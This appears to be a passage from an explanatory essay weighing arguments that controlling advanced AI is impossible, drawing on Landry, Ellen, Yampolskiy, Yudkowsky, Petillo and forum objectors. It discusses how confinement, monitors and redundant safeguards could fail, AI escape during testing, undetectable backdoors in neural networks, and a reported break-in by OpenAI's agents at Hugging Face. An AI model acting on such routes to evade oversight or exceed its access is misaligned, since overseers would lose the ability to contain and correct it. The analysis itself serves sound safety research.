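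Gumbau Mezquita gets this result by applying Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe under modification, so the same reply is available. A builder could choose a system that rewrites everything except a fixed output filter. The system might keep learning indefinitely, and every version would still satisfy the filter. Gumbau Mezquita thinks restrictions like this sacrifice generality, and his definition of AGI includes open-ended self-modification. If an AGI must be able to change any part of itself, a system with a protected filter is not AGI, but it might still do nearly everything people want from one.

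A more serious objection is that a proof about code does not establish what the code will do in the world. Yampolskiy quotes a warning that a program "proven correct" may still not do what its builders intend. Suppose a filter provably keeps the setting of a factory valve between 0 and 1. The proof does not show that every setting in this range is safe, that the valve will move as instructed, or that the gas it releases is harmless. Establishing those things requires studying valves and gases.

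This reply helps Landry more than Yampolskiy, because the dangers Landry describes are largely physical, such as worn hardware and by-products that no sensor detects. A judge that sees only inputs and outputs would miss them. But Rice's theorem also covers only what programs compute, so it cannot establish that physical control must fail. Engineers deal with the gap between computation and physical behavior by combining proofs about code with measurements of the equipment and its surroundings. This never gives certainty, but Ellen's definition of safety requires only a guaranteed limit on the chance of extinction. It remains open whether measurements could support such a limit for machinery that keeps changing.

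### Yampolskiy's position in 2026

Yampolskiy's 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, collects much of this work, and he now campaigns for a ban. He told Keating that he wants a moratorium on developing frontier models until someone solves control. If he is right that control is unsolvable, the moratorium becomes permanent, and if he is wrong, he will happily enjoy the benefits. He would still allow narrow AI tools for work such as curing diseases and mathematical research.

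Yampolskiy was less conditional in a September 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification: "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." Returning to his comparison with perpetual motion, he argued that a controllable superintelligence would have to be a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake. Confining an AI to an isolated computer protects people only temporarily, he said, because anyone who studies its outputs gives it a way to influence people. He added that a capable enough system might escape during testing, before anyone decides whether to release it. He saw a recent break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as confirmation of his 2012 warning that AI would escape confinement. The incident is good evidence that the confinement in use was weak, but not that every form of confinement must fail.

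Yampolskiy has put the chance that AI eventually causes human extinction above 99%. The show notes for *Don't Build Gods*, an episode of The Great Simplification, describe the figure as an impossibility claim "rather than a calibrated forecast". That makes it hard to use as a probability, since safety can be impossible to guarantee even when the risk is low.

### Comparing the two cases

| | Landry, as Ellen presents him | Yampolskiy |
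|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to be in control? | The machinery, over its own effects | Humanity, over a superintelligence |
| What fails? | Detecting and correcting enough of those effects | Keeping people both safe and in charge with certainty |
| Over what time? | Decades to centuries | Possibly from the first tests onwards |
| What kind of argument? | Limits on control, plus selection among machine parts | A paradox about orders, theorems about programs and limits on prediction |
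| Is extinction certain? | Yes, in the long run | Not according to the 2022 paper, but over 99% likely in his public statements |
| What policy follows? | Never build self-sufficient learning machinery | Ban general superintelligence, at least until someone solves control |

The difference over who is in control matters most for a benevolent AI. If a superintelligence ran the world kindly and kept everyone alive, Yampolskiy would say that people had lost control, but by Ellen's definition the AI would be safe as long as its kindness could be relied on to last. Landry claims it could not last. He told Rutt that AGI would permanently end all life, which is a stronger claim than any of Yampolskiy's proofs supports.

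Yampolskiy and Landry both see benefits in narrow AI and want nobody to build general AI, but they would ban different things. A superintelligence that depended on human technicians for its hardware would fall under Yampolskiy's moratorium but outside Ellen's definition of general AI. If someone found a way to make a superintelligence reliably follow human instructions, that might meet Yampolskiy's condition for lifting the moratorium. Landry would still object if the system could maintain and reproduce itself, because he thinks its side effects would eventually escape the control of the people instructing it.

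## The case that control has not been shown to be impossible

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to end in disaster, but he does not claim that controlling it is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he gave a long list of reasons to expect the first superintelligence to kill everyone, and wrote that people are "not on course to solve" these problems in time. He guessed that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from 100 years in the future containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, but he argued that without it they have to succeed on the first attempt.

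Landry and Ellen deny that anyone could ever write such a textbook. Yudkowsky's claim is easier to defend because it concerns only current methods and the time available. All three want people to stop building towards superintelligence. They differ on whether a long pause would help, since more research could eventually solve the problem as Yudkowsky describes it, but not as Landry describes it.

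### Can a capable system hold off selection?

Mitchell Porter objected, in the comments under *The Control Problem*, that the argument shows only practical difficulty. Porter agreed that selection would push machinery towards what machines need, but did not see why this pressure could never be overcome. People toilet-train infants, and most Hindus in India do not eat cows, though they easily could. Similarly, an AI might have an instinct against pollution, and a civilisation of AIs might have a taboo against exploiting the Earth.

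Ellen replied that infants depend on their parents and that cows need much the same environment as people, whereas self-sufficient machinery would not need people. Restraint would also have to be almost universal, because even a small group of machines that ignored the taboo could keep growing. This last point assumes that the other machines would let the group grow. Societies often punish people who break their taboos, and machines might do the same.

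Porter also suggested that a superintelligence could stay stable for aeons with many redundant safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once. A commenter called Dakara later suggested to Petillo that an AI could have 100 layers of defence. If one layer malfunctioned, the other 99 would report the fault and the AI would replace that layer.

How well this works depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose three safeguards vote on whether a component is faulty, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two or more are wrong together in about 0.03% of cases. With five safeguards, the majority is wrong in about 0.001% of cases. But if there is also a 0.1% chance that every safeguard is wrong at once, perhaps because they all run the same code, the failure rate cannot fall below 0.1%, even with 100 safeguards.

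Independence is hard to achieve. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

Long-term safety also depends on whether the remaining risk falls. If each round of self-modification carries a 0.1% risk of disaster, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is about 37%. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves every round, the chance of surviving is about 99.8%, however many rounds follow. Porter's aeons of stability require a falling risk, which the machinery might achieve by learning from near misses. Landry expects the opposite, because selection would favour the variants that every safeguard misses. Neither has data on how the risk would change.

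On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, another commenter imagined a single AI that runs the world and wants people to survive. This AI could understand Landry's argument as well as anyone. It would see that selection among its parts threatened people, and would make sure that its own decisions determined what happened. It might design a successor with enough error correction to keep its copies intact until the heat death of the universe. If nothing else worked, it would shut itself down, along with every other AI.

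Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a more developed case for lasting stability in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of values exactly, and to run institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. The outcome could be very good or very bad, depending on the values.

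Digital storage makes the first part plausible, because a computer can keep many copies of a file, compare them and repair any that differ. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between daily checks. If the flips are independent, 11 copies could preserve a terabyte of data for a trillion years with about a one-in-a-million chance of any error.

Ellen told the EA Forum commenter that this kind of argument gives error correction a "magical quality". Methods that repair flipped bits or garbled messages would not find a virus in an application. The problem is harder with neural networks. Ellen cites a result that someone who trains a network can hide a backdoor (a secret trigger for bad behaviour) that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the network's internals. This supports Ellen's view that some harmful changes are undetectable in practice.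 But an adversary designs this backdoor using cryptography, and the result does not show that selection would produce one.

The lock-in argument is convincing when applied to a file that describes values, but Landry and Ellen doubt that machinery would keep acting on the file as the machinery changed. Preserved copies of the original AI could inspect later systems for drift, but Ellen would object that these copies, like any fixed controller, would eventually fail to understand the systems they were inspecting.

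Prometheus, a commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, compared an aligned AI to a villager bitten by a werewolf. If the villager learns that he will kill everyone at the next full moon, he will kill himself first. Landry replied that Prometheus was assuming what needed to be proved, namely that the AI is aligned and stays aligned for long enough. But Petillo's post is about whether alignment would be enough, so Prometheus was entitled to start from an aligned AI.

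Petillo's better answer was that the AI might find out too late. If it tried to shut itself down after spreading across the world, the components that were hardest to shut down would be the most likely to survive. An AI still confined to a laboratory could shut down safely, but that would not prevent someone from building another.

Another commenter in the thread doubted that small errors must build up, because people run many systems with very low failure rates by keeping backups and not pushing the systems to their limits, and a superintelligence should be better at this. A reply defending Landry's argument cited a Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024, when by luck nobody was sitting beside it. Boeing and its regulator had procedures to prevent this and had already become more careful after two earlier crashes, but workers left out the bolts and nobody noticed.

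The incident shows that careful control sometimes fails, which the commenter had not denied, but not that errors keep building up. The plane landed safely, and the regulator grounded similar planes until airlines had inspected them. The reply is stronger on learning. Engineers discover from accidents which factors they have overlooked, so over time they overlook fewer. But machinery that keeps learning would keep creating new factors to overlook, and nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Smaller accidents might still give warning, unless the danger grew undetectably.

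A sceptic pointed out that failures in automated chip factories do not accumulate until everyone inside is dead. Ellen replied that these factories need workers, suppliers and customers, so a factory that killed too many people would stop running. Self-sufficient machinery would not have this check and would have to rely on its control system alone. Ellen is right that this makes industry's safety record weaker evidence than it first appears, but it does not show that the control system must fail.

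### Does control grow faster than what it has to control?

Petillo condensed the control inequality into a formula in a comment that appears in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*:

*y* = *x*^*a* − *x*^*b*

Here *x* is the AI's capability and *y* is its effect on the world, where positive is good. The exponent *a* sets how fast the control system's power grows with capability, and *b* sets how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If *b* is larger than *a*, *y* is negative whenever capability is above 1, and it falls further as capability rises. Below 1 the AI does some good, but Petillo assumes it would be too weak to avert a disaster, for example by stopping someone else from building a dangerous AI.

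The sign of *y* depends on which exponent is larger. At a capability of 100, *y* is about −58 if *a* is 1 and *b* is 1.1, and about +58 if the two values are swapped. Nobody has measured either exponent or defined the unit of capability needed to measure them. Petillo calls both premises factual claims about how AI works, but found the relevant writing on control theory too complex to follow and so is not sure what would prove them.

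The formula also assumes that control exactly matches what is needed at a capability of 1, but a system could start with more. If it starts with ten times the control it needs, and *b* exceeds *a* by 0.1, the need overtakes control only after capability has grown by a factor of ten billion. So even if *b* is larger, a system whose capability stopped growing early enough could remain under control.

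Dakara similarly suggested that an AI could stop improving its intelligence or deliberately make itself simpler. Petillo answered that someone else would then build an AI without this restraint, and that preventing them would take a great deal of power. This may well be true, but it is a claim about competition between developers and doesn't establish a limit on what control can do.

Ellen expects the amount that needs controlling to grow faster than any power of *x*, because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of components. Twenty components form 190 pairs but more than a million possible groups. If a controller had to track every group, it would soon fall behind. But a modern processor has billions of transistors and works reliably, because its designers limit which parts can affect which others. Machinery that redesigned itself could keep similar limits,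 although selection would favor parts that got around them.

In *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, Petillo gives a more intuitive reason to expect control to fall behind. He compares an AGI to the psychohistorian in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, who uses mathematical models and gentle nudges to guide a civilisation. Other people picture a clever robot that might leave the Earth, or a puppet-master in command of loyal machines. The psychohistorian's models work because chaos averages out over large populations. Petillo thinks an AGI's models would keep being wrong in major ways, and that pushing harder would only cause more unintended effects.

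One reader objected that chaos comes in degrees, and that a superintelligence would be much closer to the puppet-master. Petillo accepted this as a valid crux. The weather, for example, is chaotic, yet anyone can predict that Rome will be warmer in July than in January. The conditions people need to survive might be as hard to predict as next month's storms or as easy as the seasons, and some may be harder to predict than others.

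Petillo also thinks humanity has a protection an AGI would lack. People who damage the natural world eventually harm themselves, which gives them a reason to stop. Dakara replied that an AGI's values and security systems could play the same role. The AGI could build a mechanism that disabled it whenever it harmed people, so that its survival depended on theirs. Petillo agreed that the relative strength of these forces was a crux, and wanted people to investigate it rigorously.

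### Is there a proof?

A proof of the control inequality would settle these disputes if its premises were true of real machinery. Ellen declined to link to one, comparing the argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which also used an unfamiliar formal language. Ellen added that conversations usually fail unless the other person spends at least a fifth as much time understanding the argument as Ellen spends explaining it. Asking for patience with a difficult argument is reasonable, but Gödel published a complete proof, and the mathematician John von Neumann grasped the result as soon as he heard about it in 1930.

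Landry's private terminology makes his reasoning harder to check. One critic looked through *An Immanent Metaphysics* (517 pages in full) and complained that it uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in non-standard senses. The critic thought it was Landry's job to present the claim in a standard form. Ellen said the group now called the argument "formal reasoning" rather than a proof, but noted that valid proofs do not have to use mathematical notation. That is true, but other people still need to know what each term means and which steps the rules allow.

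Ellen has acknowledged that no theorem in mathematical notation proves uncontainability, and recruited people through AI Safety Camp to try to construct one. The recruits were to start from the hashiness model, a toy model that Landry and Anders Sandberg developed over five conversations. The name comes from hash functions, which mix their inputs so thoroughly that changing one input bit changes about half the output bits. Sandberg proposed studying families of functions that differ in complexity and in how much they mix information. One function would represent the AGI, and the question would be when a control system could keep its outputs within a desired set.

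In a simplified version of the problem, a controller chooses the AGI's input to get a safe output. If the function from input to output hardly mixes its input, the controller can work out which input to choose. If the function behaves like a perfect hash, the controller can only try inputs one by one, which takes about a trillion tries on average when one output in a trillion is safe, and about two when half are safe. If the controller cannot test an input before its effects reach the world, it gets only one try.

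Such a model could show precisely when control fails, but not whether the real world meets those conditions. Ellen asks how many of the machinery's possible outputs would be lethal, and how thoroughly the lethal ones are mixed in among the safe ones. A theorem would require answers to both questions. One reason to think neural networks are far from perfect hashes is that they learn through small adjustments, which works only if small changes usually have small effects. The networks' effects on society and the ecosystem could be much harder to trace.

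The critic of Landry's terminology expected the work with Sandberg to produce a sound theorem, but with premises too strong for anyone to learn much about AI from it. Sandberg seems to have had a similar concern. The programme for the *Limits to Control Workshop*, held at the University of Louisville in June 2025, included his talk on theoretical limits to control, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" Thibaud Veron planned to present toy models of control. The programme also listed two forthcoming papers, one on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Veron, and one on a logical framework by Richard Everheart.

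When another reader asked for a short formal argument, Ellen replied that a simple model would leave things out, while a complete one would overwhelm people. The complexity of a complete model is less of an obstacle now that AI systems prove and formalise major theorems. A computer can check every step of a formalised proof, but people still have to check that the definitions and the theorem match what was intended.

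The argument therefore mainly lacks a precise statement of the control inequality. The statement would have to specify which machinery and controllers it covers, how variants arise and spread, and which conditions kill people. One version might be that for every such controller, the chance of reaching those conditions within 500 years is above some figure. An AI system could try to prove or refute that. Even a computer-checked proof would show only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so engineers and biologists would still have to find out whether the premises are true.
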